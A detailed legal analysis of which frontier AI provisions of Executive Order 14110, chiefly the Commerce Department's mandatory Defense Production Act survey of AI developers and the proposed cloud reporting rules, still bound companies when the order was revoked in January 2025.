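# Which frontier AI provisions of Executive Order 14110 were legally in force when it was revoked in January 2025

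## How the 2023 order could bind anyone, and what the orders of January 2025 did to it

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order covered many subjects, including immigration, patents and health care. Section 4, on safety and security, contained its measures on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the computing power they depend on.

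An executive order is a written instruction from the President to the executive branch. Every duty in the frontier AI provisions of Executive Order 14110 falls on an official, including the duty to make companies report. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes the order as applying primarily to the government and not to the private sector. This description is closer to the text than the broader reading that many readers adopted. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, summarised the order as a mandate that large AI developers and cloud providers share safety tests and other critical information with the government.

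"In force" has two meanings here. The whole order was in force for a cabinet secretary until Trump revoked it, but a provision was in force for a company only if some other legal instrument had turned the President's instruction into an obligation.

### The frontier AI provisions and the officials they addressed

In the text printed in the Federal Register (2023), Biden distributed the work as follows:

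- Section 4.1: the Secretary of Commerce, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), writes guidelines for safe development and for red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its flaws. The Secretary of Energy builds tools for evaluating models.
- Section 4.2(a) and (b): the Secretary of Commerce requires reports from developers of the largest models and from holders of the largest computing clusters, and defines which models and clusters count.
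- Section 4.2(c) to (e): the Secretary of Commerce proposes regulations under which cloud companies would report foreign customers who train large models, and would have their foreign resellers verify who is renting.
- Section 4.3: agencies that oversee critical infrastructure assess the risks of AI in their sectors. The Secretaries of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security write reports, run pilot projects and adapt guidelines.
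- Section 4.4: Homeland Security evaluates whether AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Defense commissions a study. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy writes a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and agencies that fund life-science research make use of it a condition of their money.
- Section 4.6: the Secretary of Commerce consults the public about models whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's outputs) anyone can download, and reports to the President.
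- Section 4.8: two senior White House aides oversee the drafting of a National Security Memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI.

The order's reach was limited even within the government. Its definition of "agency" excludes the independent regulatory agencies, and Biden only "encouraged" them to join the work on critical infrastructure.

The most important words in the list are the verbs in section 4.2. In 4.2(a), Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to "require" information from companies within 90 days, citing the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute on industrial preparedness. In 4.2(c) and (d), he directed the Secretary to "propose regulations" within 90 and 180 days, respectively. Because a proposed regulation doesn't bind anyone, Commerce could fully carry out 4.2(c) without placing any new obligation on cloud companies, but to carry out 4.2(a) it had to demand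 information from at least one company.

That demand was to cover dual-use foundation models. The order defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that are useful across many contexts and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards still met the definition. Developers were to report their training plans and the security around them, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests.

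Because capability is hard to measure in advance, Biden set interim thresholds based on computing power. Until the Secretary set other technical conditions, reporting would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. It would also apply to computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, if the machines were in one data centre and joined by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. Commerce was to use these thresholds to identify which companies to ask for reports, but the thresholds did not require any developer to report unasked.

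### From a statute to a duty on a company

A President has no general power to command private firms. Under settled law, an executive order has legal effect only if its authority comes from the Constitution or an act of Congress (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*, Congressional Research Service).

The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills to keep them running through a threatened strike. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them because no statute or clause of the Constitution gave Truman that power. Courts now use the test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, under which the President's authority is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest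 when the President acts against Congress's will.

The order needed a statute behind it to bind companies. Biden cited one for each of the two parts of section 4.2 that applied to them, which is how a President tries to bring himself within the first of Jackson's situations. He cited the DPA for the reports from developers. For the cloud rules he relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives the President powers over foreign transactions once he has declared a national emergency. Whether the DPA covers AI developers is a separate question.

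Richards describes an earlier use of the DPA that shows the mechanism. Congress authorises the President in the DPA to prioritise defence-related contracts and to allocate materials and facilities. In April 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, Trump found that meat and poultry met the statute's criteria. He delegated his power over those supplies to the Secretary of Agriculture and instructed the Secretary to take appropriate action to keep processors operating. The same document therefore contained a delegation (the transfer of a statutory power to an agency head) and a direction (the instruction to use it). Any duty on a processor would still have to come from what the Secretary then did.

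The same steps apply to the 2023 order, and revocation acts on only some of them.

| Step | Who acts | What revoking the 2023 order did to it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress grants the President a power | Nothing |
| Delegation | The President transfers the power to an agency head | Ended it if the 2023 order itself held the delegation; nothing if another order held it |
| Direction | The President instructs the agency head to use the power | Ended it |
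| Demand or final rule | The agency puts a duty on companies | Nothing by itself; the agency has to withdraw the demand or repeal the rule |

Biden's order handled the two statutes differently. Section 4.2(e) explicitly authorised the Secretary of Commerce to use all the President's IEEPA powers for the cloud rules. That grant ended when Trump revoked the order. Section 4.2(a) contained no such grant for the DPA, but Executive Order 13603 of 2012 had already delegated DPA powers to agency heads. Trump has kept that 2012 order in use, and amended it in March 2026 through *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (Federal Register, 2026).

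Companies and universities can also take on duties by agreement, as when a contractor accepts the terms of a contract or a laboratory accepts the conditions of a federal grant. Section 4.4 directed funding agencies to include a DNA screening requirement in their awards. A laboratory with no federal money and no other tie to the government would have had no duty under that section.

Most of the provisions listed above were never meant to end in a binding obligation on anyone outside the government. NIST guidelines are advisory, and reports to the President only inform him. Section 4.3 went a little further. In it, Biden asked his staff to coordinate steps by which the government would "mandate" safety guidelines for critical infrastructure "through regulatory or other appropriate action", so the obligation would still have required a later regulation or other action. The Bureau of Industry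 and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that handled both halves of section 4.2, issued one demand, the survey it sent to selected developers on 26 January 2024. Its two draft regulations, one for developers and one for cloud companies, were still drafts a year later.

### The words of revocation

Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), revoked the 2023 order. Section 2 opens with the operative sentence, "The following executive actions are hereby revoked", and then lists 78 actions, including the 2023 order as item (ggg). The opening statement of purpose deals with diversity programmes, the border and climate policy. The document mentions AI only in the title of the 2023 order.

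The revocation took effect immediately and without conditions. It contains no clause cancelling what agencies had already done under the listed orders, and no saving clause, the usual way to state that earlier acts stay valid. The status of those acts has to be worked out from three other passages.

Section 3(b) directs the heads of the White House domestic policy and economic policy councils to review all government actions taken under the revoked orders and then "take necessary steps to rescind, replace, or amend such actions as appropriate". Section 3(c) directs the National Security Advisor to review every National Security Memorandum issued under Biden and recommend, within 45 days, which ones to rescind. The kind of memorandum that section 4.8 of the 2023 order had called for was therefore subject to a separate review and was not revoked with that order. Section 4(a) preserves "the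 authority granted by law" to any agency or its head.

Section 4(a) is weaker evidence than it looks, because presidents routinely put this sentence into executive orders, including the 2023 order (section 13). It confirms that Commerce kept whatever powers Congress had given it, but it does not address a questionnaire that Commerce had sent a year earlier. Section 3(b) is more useful, because an instruction to rescind earlier actions "as appropriate" implies that some of them were still in effect.

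The revocation on 20 January ended the Secretary of Commerce's instructions to require reports from developers and to keep the technical thresholds up to date. Agencies no longer had to produce the yearly risk assessments under section 4.3. The revocation also removed section 12, in which Biden had created the White House AI Council to coordinate the work. It did not affect reports and studies that agencies had already completed.

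Revoking the 2023 order did not end the national emergency on which its cloud provisions rested. President Barack Obama had declared that emergency, over malicious cyber activity, in Executive Order 13694 in 2015, and Trump left that order in place. In a letter to the Speaker of the U.S. House of Representatives, printed as *House Document 119-28*, Trump reported that he had revoked the 2023 order and that the emergency "remains in effect". In a second letter to the Speaker, *House Document 119-29*, he reported that the same revoking order had terminated the national emergency over the West Bank. That emergency ended because Biden had declared it in one of the orders that Trump revoked.

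The same holds for delegations. When Trump wanted to remove a DPA delegation, he named it. The White House's March 2025 list of further rescissions includes a 2022 determination that delegated DPA authority to secure the supply of infant formula.

### Why an agency's act can outlast the order behind it

Revocation raised the question, in many fields at once, of what happens when a President revokes an order but the regulations that implement it still exist. Government contractors commonly asked this, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *President Trump Rescinds 78 Executive Orders and Presidential Memorandums*.

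It is well established that a President can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature, but that the Secretary of Commerce cannot repeal a final rule that way. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how agencies make rules, treats amending or repealing a rule as rulemaking. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not subject to the APA's requirements, but this exemption does not extend to agencies. Brannon (2018), in *Can a President Amend Regulations by Executive Order?*, concludes that an agency carrying out a presidential directive will likely have to go through notice and comment to create, amend or repeal a rule, even when it is using a power the President delegated to it. A federal appeals court confirmed in 1996 that people who object to a directive can sue the officials who enforce it.

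To rescind a rule, the agency must also explain why it is departing from its earlier policy and show that the new policy fits the statute and that there are good reasons for it. Courts generally examine a rescission as closely as a rule's adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*. Saying only that the President has revoked the underlying order would be a weak explanation if the statute that authorizes the rule is still in force.

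Presidents have drafted revocations on the assumption that revoking an order leaves its implementing measures in place. Richards recounts that in 2009 Obama revoked two of George W. Bush's orders on how the White House reviews regulations and, in the same document, told agency heads to rescind the orders, rules, guidelines and policies that had implemented them. That instruction would have been unnecessary if revocation alone had cancelled those measures. This example deserves limited weight because it is evidence of practice, not a court ruling, and the Bush orders dealt with the government's internal procedure.

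The authorities above are of limited help with the frontier AI provisions because they protect final rules, and neither BIS proposal had become one. The remaining issue was a demand for information, to which those authorities apply only by analogy. A recipient's duty to answer a demand made under a statute comes from the statute and from the official's power to use it at the time. The President's instruction explains only why the official acted. If BIS had that power on the day it sent a questionnaire, revoking the instruction later does not void the questionnaire.

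Revoking the 2023 order removed an agency's legal basis for acting where the order was also the source of the agency's power, as with IEEPA and the cloud rules. Where the power came from elsewhere, that basis survived, at least as a matter of strict law, even if the agency had acted only because the President told it to. In practice, a demand for information is still much easier to end than a rule. An agency can drop a questionnaire without notice, comment or published reasons, or simply stop asking, and after the revocation nothing in the 2023 order obliged BIS to continue.

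### The review order and what came of it

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025). According to its statement of purpose, the order "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but no operative section does so. Trump had already revoked the 2023 order on 20 January, and on 23 January he added a procedure for dealing with everything agencies had done under it.

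Section 5(a) sets out that procedure. It directs the President's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to "immediately review" all policies, directives, regulations, orders and other actions taken under the 2023 order. With the agencies concerned, they must identify any that conflict with or obstruct the new policy in section 2, which is to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Agency heads must then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law".

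The order includes the word "propose" because, under the APA, an agency usually has to propose repealing a final rule before it can repeal it. Where an agency could not finish at once, Trump directed it to grant "all available exemptions" that the existing measure allowed until it finished. Since an exemption is only useful if the requirement still applies, this is the clearest sign in the January documents that the White House did not think revoking the 2023 order had ended every measure taken under it, although a President's drafting choices do not settle what the law is.

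Section 5(a) is a direction, like most of the 2023 order, so it did not rescind anything itself either. A company that owed a report to BIS on 22 January still owed it on 24 January, unless BIS said otherwise or the demand had already ended.

Section 5(b) gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and rulemaking, 60 days to revise two memoranda, M-24-10 and M-24-18. These governed how federal agencies used and bought AI, and they put no direct duty on frontier developers. OMB replaced both in April 2025 with M-25-21 and M-25-22.

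The results of the wider review are harder to trace, because Trump set no deadline for it and did not require the three officials to publish their findings. Shortly after he signed the order, the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* described the full effect of the revocation as "still being assessed". In December 2025 Trump referred to the review order in the opening section of another order on AI, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It is unclear whether the reviewers ever published a single list of the actions they identified. For any one measure, the responsible agency's later actions are better evidence, such as withdrawing a draft, replacing a document, changing an entry on its regulatory agenda or letting a programme lapse.

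### The regulatory freeze and the two drafts

A third document from that week, the memorandum *Regulatory Freeze Pending Review* (Federal Register, 2025), is relevant to the unfinished rules. Trump signed it on 20 January and addressed it to all agencies. Such freezes are routine. Before the inauguration, the Congressional Research Service described their standard contents in *Responses to Midnight Rulemaking* and expected the incoming administration to follow its predecessors.

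The effect a freeze can have on a rule depends on how far the rule has got. Carey (2016), in the Congressional Research Service paper *Can a New Administration Undo a Previous Administration's Regulations?*, explains that a new administration has to go through rulemaking to change or repeal a final rule, but may be able to stop an unfinished one immediately. In the usual sequence Carey describes, the agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, takes and considers public comments, and then publishes a final rule. Nobody has to comply until the final rule takes effect, which in most cases cannot happen until at least 30 days after publication.

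Trump's memorandum had a separate instruction for each stage:

- Agencies were not to propose or issue any rule until an official whom Trump had appointed or designated had reviewed and approved it.
- They were to withdraw any rule that they had sent to the Office of the Federal Register but that had not yet appeared in print.
- For rules already published but not yet in effect, they were to consider a delay of 60 days.

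The third instruction asked agencies only to consider the step it described. *Implementation of Regulatory Freeze* (Vaeth, 2025), the guidance that OMB's acting director sent out the same day, repeated the word "consider". None of the three instructions applied to rules already in effect.

The memorandum defined "rule" broadly enough to include proposed rules, notices of inquiry, guidance documents and general statements of policy on technical issues, so an agency preparing new AI guidance could have needed sign-off too. Trump also authorised the OMB director to set up a review of pending "collections of information" under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the statute that governs official questionnaires, but this did not cancel any surveys.

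Only the freeze's first instruction affected the two BIS proposals. BIS had published both in 2024, so there was no unpublished rule to withdraw, and as proposals they had no effective date to postpone. The freeze left them on the public record but stopped BIS from making either one final without a Trump appointee's approval. The IEEPA grant in section 4.2(e) was revoked the same day, so a final cloud rule would have needed another source of authority.

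## The mandatory survey of AI developers

BIS sent the survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had selected, two days before the 90-day deadline in section 4.2(a). It is the only legal demand on private companies known to have come from the 2023 order's frontier AI provisions. Biden had asked for information "on an ongoing basis", but a company can finish a questionnaire by answering it once. Whether the survey still bound anyone in January 2025 depends largely on whether it required companies to keep reporting after their first response.

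### What BIS asked, and whom

BIS does not appear to have published the questionnaire. The fullest official account is a short passage in the rule BIS proposed in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). BIS wrote that it had collected information "responsive to the requirements of section 4.2(a)" through a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models.

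The questions therefore probably followed the order's three headings: training plans, model weights and red-team results. Mintz's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (2024), a law firm's note for clients, reproduced those headings six days after BIS sent the survey. In September BIS listed a fourth as though it were part of the order, covering any other information on the safety and reliability of the models, or on activities or risks of concern to national security. If BIS also put that question in the January survey, recipients would have had trouble knowing when they had answered it completely.

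BIS wanted the results of red-team tests that a company had already run. It named four subjects in September: whether a model makes it easier for non-state actors to obtain biological weapons, whether it can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, whether someone could use it to influence real or virtual events, and whether it could replicate or spread itself. Section 4.2(a) did not direct the Secretary to make companies run tests, and a developer that had never tested for any of these could truthfully have replied that it had no results.

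BIS has not disclosed the recipients' names or number. Press coverage in January mentioned OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but only as a journalist's examples of companies the demand would affect. In September BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all well-resourced technology firms, exceeded its proposed rule's thresholds for models and computing clusters. It added that the threshold for models was above all or virtually all models then in use. Those figures don't cover the January survey, but they suggest that few companies received it. They also help explain why BIS chose companies partly by their plans, since a survey in January 2024 limited to finished models trained with more than 10^26 operations might have had no recipients.

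At least some recipients answered, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) referred in September to companies that had "completed the survey". It said that those which had "already submitted complete information" would not have to report the same activity again. BIS gave no response rate and has published no findings. Even a compulsory survey may not get a full response. BIS assumed that a quarter of recipients would not reply when it estimated the survey programme's costs in its *Supporting Statement*, a justification written in 2025 to keep the programme approved. That estimate covers about 28,000 companies a year, many of them small suppliers, so it is a poor guide to how a handful of large AI developers behaved.

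### From the letter to the answer

BIS already had a procedure for surveys like this one, set out in Part 702 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It has conducted more than 150 of them since 1986, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* on another industry survey. If BIS treated AI developers like other recipients, the process went as follows.

Each company received a personalised letter signed by management at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a fact sheet on the project and directions to a web page with the questionnaire in Excel and PDF form. The duty to answer began with that letter, because section 702.4 of the regulations requires everyone who receives a survey to submit a "complete and adequate response" within the time stated in the letter.

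The regulation relies on section 705 of the DPA, which lets the government compel information from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. BIS held that power through Executive Order 13603, so a recipient's obligation came from the statute and Part 702, not from the 2023 order. Critics disputed this use of the DPA. Representative Jay Obernolte challenged Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo about it in a hearing described in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), and *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) also disputes it. No recipient is known to have challenged it in court.

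A company could ask BIS for an exemption from the survey. BIS may exempt a company that, for example, has no physical presence in the United States, has no connection with the technology in question, or has been in business for less than a year. A newly founded AI laboratory might have used the last of these grounds. Asking for an exemption or for more time did not suspend the deadline. Extensions generally last no more than two weeks.

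The regulations state that the statutory duty to respond overrides private agreements, so a developer could not refuse to answer because it had promised secrecy to a cloud supplier or an outside testing firm. The developer also had to give BIS the specific facts it asked for. BIS treats a response that contains only aggregate figures as non-compliance and can return an inadequate response with a new deadline.

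BIS must keep survey responses confidential unless the Under Secretary for Industry and Security determines that withholding them is contrary to the interest of the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. BIS shares survey information outside the government only in aggregate form. With so few AI developers, even aggregate results might have revealed a good deal about individual companies, which may partly explain why no findings have appeared.

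If a company refused to answer, BIS could issue a subpoena. If the company ignored that too, the government could ask a federal district court to order it to complete the survey. Wilful refusal is also a crime under section 705(c) of the DPA, with the same maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. The fine would mean little to a company that spends billions of dollars training models, so the court order and possible prison time for those responsible were the more serious threats. There is no public record of a subpoena or prosecution over the AI survey.

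### The control number

If the survey lacked a valid control number, a recipient could lawfully have ignored it. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody can be required to respond to a federal information request covered by the Act, or be penalized for not responding, unless the request displays a currently valid number from OMB. This protection applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it would have barred the DPA's penalty as well. BIS normally prints the number and its expiry date on the cover page.

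OMB has given the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a single number, 0694-0119, for a programme of industry surveys. This arrangement, known as a generic clearance, lets BIS send out new surveys faster than if each needed a separate full approval. The AI survey almost certainly used this clearance. BIS's 2025 statement lists a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among the surveys conducted under the number since the previous approval. The list has no dates, so matching this title to the January 2024 survey is an inference, but BIS has announced no other compulsory survey of AI developers.

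A reluctant developer might have argued that the clearance did not cover this survey. BIS describes most surveys under the clearance as asking about employment, finances, supply chains and similar matters, with a few non-standard questions in some cases. Questions about model weights and red-team tests differ greatly from the standard ones. But BIS may not have needed clearance, because the Paperwork Reduction Act generally applies only when an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people, and BIS may have surveyed fewer companies than that. Nobody is known to have raised either argument.

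The number was very probably still valid when Trump revoked the 2023 order. BIS described it as current in September 2024, and in June 2025 it asked to extend what it again called a current collection. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), which made that request, classed responses as mandatory and cited section 705 of the DPA together with Executive Orders 12656 and 13603. Neither that request nor BIS's September 2024 list of authorities for the collection cited the 2023 order. The revocation therefore left the paperwork for BIS surveys intact. However, a valid number only permits BIS to ask, and a company has no duty to respond until BIS sends it a survey.

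### Companies that never received a letter

The duty in Part 702 depends on receiving a survey, not on the size of a model, so the thresholds in section 4.2(b), which Biden addressed to the Secretary of Commerce, did not bind any company by themselves. If a developer finished a model in December 2024 that had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, it had no duty to report the model unless BIS had sent it a survey. A company that did receive the survey had to respond even if all its models were below the threshold.

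In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have bound companies directly. "Covered U.S. persons" who passed its thresholds, or planned to within six months, would have had to notify BIS every quarter without waiting for a letter. BIS had not finalized the rule when Trump took office.

Reporting at the time confused these distinctions. *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, a Wired article carried by Stanford Emerging Technology Review, gave the threshold for models as 10^26 operations per second. The order used operations per second, a measure of speed, only for computing clusters, and set the threshold for models by the total number of operations used in training. The article also described the survey as a "rule" that could take effect the following week.

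In the second half of Section 4.2(a), Biden told the Secretary to require reports from any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster, including its location and computing power. That description covers a university or data-centre company that has never trained a large model of its own.

There is no sign that BIS surveyed such owners. Its September account mentions only companies that were developing or planning to develop models, and Covington & Burling's *Every Quarter, On the Quarter* (2024) describes the recipients in the same way. In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), a fact sheet of 29 January, the White House stated that developers had to report their models and that "they must likewise report large computing clusters". Since "they"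 refers to the developers, this fits a survey that asked AI companies about their own hardware. A company such as Google, which builds models and owns data centres, could have reported its clusters in such a survey. On this evidence BIS had carried out only part of Biden's instruction on clusters, although the White House announced in the same fact sheet that agencies had completed all their 90-day actions.

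Developers of biological models were in a similar position. BIS left these models, which had their own threshold of 10^23 operations, out of its September proposal and wrote that it would address them "in a separate survey". It does not seem to have sent that survey. BIS's 2025 list of completed surveys has five titles. Only the frontier AI assessment concerns AI, and none of the titles refers to biological models or computing clusters. The list is not conclusive, because BIS could have included biological questions in the frontier assessment or sent a survey to so few companies that it did not need the control number. But there is no public evidence that it did either, so BIS appears never to have demanded a report on a model because it had passed the 10^23 threshold.

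### Whether the duty continued after the first answer

Officials initially described a continuing duty to report. On 26 January 2024, the day BIS issued the survey, Raimondo said at Stanford University's Hoover Institution that companies would have to share information "every time they train a new large language model", along with their safety data. Three days later the White House announced that developers "now must share this information". Fox News reported that developers would now have to report safety test results to the Department of Commerce, and a reader could reasonably have concluded that a permanent reporting system had begun.

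Even lawyers who followed the subject were unsure what had happened. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) mentioned a survey but described the administration as still preparing to use the DPA. After BIS published its proposed rule in September, Mayer Brown told clients that the White House's January statement "now appears" to have referred to the initial survey (2024, reprinted by Mondaq as *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*).

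Statements by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in September suggest that the survey was a single round of questions. BIS described the survey in the past tense and called it a "pilot survey" in a press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The stronger evidence is that the proposed rule would have required companies that had already answered to report any additions, updates or changes since the survey. BIS would have had little reason to create that duty if the survey already imposed it. The law firm Skadden made the same distinction in *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024), writing that BIS could already conduct industry surveys and that the proposed rule would add "ongoing periodic reporting".

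Raimondo's remark could still be consistent with a single questionnaire. In its surveys, BIS usually asks for three years of past data and an estimate for the year ahead, so a developer could have used one response to report every training run it expected to carry out in 2024. She may also have been describing the whole system that Commerce intended to build, starting with the survey.

BIS probably asked for information only once, but a continuing duty cannot be ruled out while the questionnaire remains unpublished. Part 702 allows BIS to demand information through a survey or any "other request for information", and does not limit it to one question at one time. BIS could have asked recipients to send updates for a fixed period, or written to them again later in 2024. No request for updates or second letter has become public, and BIS did not mention either in September, when it had every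 reason to explain how the new reports would fit with existing ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not formally announced the end of the AI survey either. When another of its industry surveys finished, BIS replaced the survey's page with a notice that it "has been completed", but no such notice is known for the AI survey. The nearest equivalent is the 2025 list, which includes the frontier AI assessment among surveys BIS had already conducted. Even without a notice, a company has no remaining duty once it has sent the complete and adequate response that the regulation requires.

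### The position on 20 January 2025

Trump revoked the 2023 order 360 days after BIS sent the survey. The revocation's effect on a company depended on whether BIS had asked it for information and whether it had answered.

| Company's situation | What it owed BIS that day | What revocation changed |
|---|---|---|
| It had answered the survey in full | Nothing more | Nothing; BIS still had to keep the answers confidential |
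| It had not answered, or BIS had returned its answer as inadequate | A complete answer, under Part 702 (no known case) | Nothing by itself; BIS could pursue the answer or drop the matter |
| BIS had required it to send updates | Those updates, for as long as the demand lasted (no known case) | Nothing by itself; BIS could cancel the demand |
| It had passed a threshold but BIS had not written to it | Nothing | BIS no longer had an instruction to ask |
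| It owned a large cluster but developed no models | Nothing, unless BIS had written to it (no known case) | BIS no longer had an instruction to ask |
| It had a biological model above 10^23 operations | Nothing, unless BIS had written to it (no known case) | BIS no longer had an instruction to send the promised survey |

Most recipients were probably in the first situation. Revocation could not undo answers companies had already given, and it did not require BIS to return or destroy the information.

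A company may still have had an unanswered survey when the order was revoked, but this is unlikely after so long, since extensions usually last two weeks. The revocation would not have released such a company, because the DPA and Part 702 required it to respond. In practice it faced little risk of enforcement, because the administration had just ended the policy behind the survey. BIS has discretion over subpoenas and can grant an exemption whenever it concludes that a response would be impractical or unduly time-consuming.

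BIS staff may still have been analysing the answers when Trump took office, since an assessment typically takes 12 to 18 months from the formal request to the final report. Three days later, he ordered a review of actions taken under the 2023 order, which covered any such work. Neither BIS nor the White House is known to have published what happened to that work.

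## Whether the Defense Production Act supported the demand, and whether the power outlived the order

The duty to answer the January 2024 survey came from section 705 of the DPA. If that section did not cover questions about AI models, recipients had no duty to answer them, regardless of what Biden had told the Secretary of Commerce to require. If it did, BIS could still ask the same questions after the revocation, because its power came from the statute rather than the 2023 order.

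### What section 705 allows

President Truman signed the DPA in 1950 to expand American industry during the Korean War. Its main powers are now in three titles. Title I lets the President put defence orders ahead of a company's other work. Title III lets the President pay for new production capacity through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains the rest, including section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555).

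Section 705(a) lets the President obtain information from "any person", and require reports and records, as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. He may do so by regulation, subpoena "or otherwise", and that last phrase is broad enough to cover a questionnaire. Congress specified that this power includes gathering information for industry studies that assess "the capabilities of the United States industrial base to support the national defense".

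The reach of that clause depends on what "national defense" means. Congress defined it as programmes for military and energy production or construction, military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity". The definition also covers emergency preparedness and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, which includes "cyber-based" systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy or public health.

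In 1950 the definition covered only military and atomic energy operations, according to Mehra's brief on the DPA and AI. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, and critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Each addition also broadened the purposes for which a President may use the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*. The definition still does not mention AI or the safety of commercial products.

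### The case BIS made

BIS set out its legal reasoning in a proposed rule in the Federal Register in September 2024, more than seven months after it sent the survey. BIS was justifying regular reports, but it relied on the same power and the same part of the 2023 order as it had for the survey, so this reasoning is the best public guide to how BIS would have defended the survey.

The argument starts with products that the armed forces already buy. Manufacturers use AI models to make aircraft, tanks and missile launchers more manoeuvrable and accurate, to remove noise from satellite and radar signals, and to detect cyberattacks faster. Dual-use foundation models could improve these products further, and other countries are working to build them into their defences. American defence manufacturers will therefore need them too, and the government must be ready to ensure that suitable models are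 available.

BIS then gave a defence reason for each kind of information it wanted:

- **Development plans and computing hardware.** The government has to know how many companies are building these models, and what kind, before it can decide whether to stimulate development.
- **Reliability tests.** A model that behaves unpredictably inside military equipment could injure or kill people, so the government needs to know which models are dependable enough to use.
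- **Cybersecurity.** Hostile actors could disable or manipulate a model that the defence industry relies on.
- **Dangerous capabilities.** Foreign adversaries or non-state groups might use the models to develop weapons, and the government may need to invest in countermeasures or in safeguards against theft.

BIS also cited a passage in the DPA that links American industry's international competitiveness to its ability to support the national defence.

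This reasoning is most convincing for the questions about plans and hardware, because studies of an industrial base normally count producers and measure their capacity. The questions about reliability and cybersecurity go slightly beyond that, but both obviously matter to a buyer of military equipment. The questions about dangerous capabilities are the hardest to justify this way, because they concern what users might do with a model, such as obtaining a biological weapon with its help. BIS had to argue that the answers would help the defence industry prepare.

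BIS could have made that last point more easily by quoting the full statutory definition of national defence. It quoted only the first sentence, but the second covers protecting critical infrastructure. A question about whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities fits that second sentence well. Biden had also mentioned critical infrastructure in section 4.2(a), where he described the reports as a way to ensure the continuous availability of safe and reliable AI.

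### The objections

Mehra published the most detailed case against this use of the DPA through the Mercatus Center at George Mason University in January 2025, shortly before Trump revoked the 2023 order. She accepts that section 705 is worded broadly. She mainly argues that Congress tied the power to the administration of the Act, whose purpose is to ensure that critical goods and services are available for national defence.

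Mehra supports this reading with the Act's history. President Gerald Ford used the DPA to speed up construction of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline System, and Ronald Reagan used it for research into mining rare earth minerals. Trump used it to obtain ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic. In each case the government wanted more of something tangible. Mehra argues that AI was not in short supply, and she puts the AI market's revenues at more than $214 billion in the year after Biden signed the order. In her view, the information Biden asked for looked more useful for designing future regulation than for securing supplies.

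Mehra also objects that there was no crisis. She describes the risks in the 2023 order as speculative, and compares the order with Biden's earlier use of the DPA to plan for pandemics that had not yet happened. She also applies the test to Trump, and thinks his order on meat processing exceeded the statute because the disruption affected only one part of the food industry.

Mehra's remaining argument is that the reporting requirements might be significant enough to trigger the major questions doctrine, because companies would have to pay for compliance and might have to delay products. Under this doctrine, courts hesitate to read a statute as giving the executive a power of great economic or political significance unless Congress has clearly granted it. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about regulating power plants. Mehra also notes that legislators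 in 45 states introduced 694 AI bills in 2024, which suggests an active political debate that Congress had not yet settled. However, she does not estimate the cost, and she acknowledges that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to agency regulations, not executive orders.

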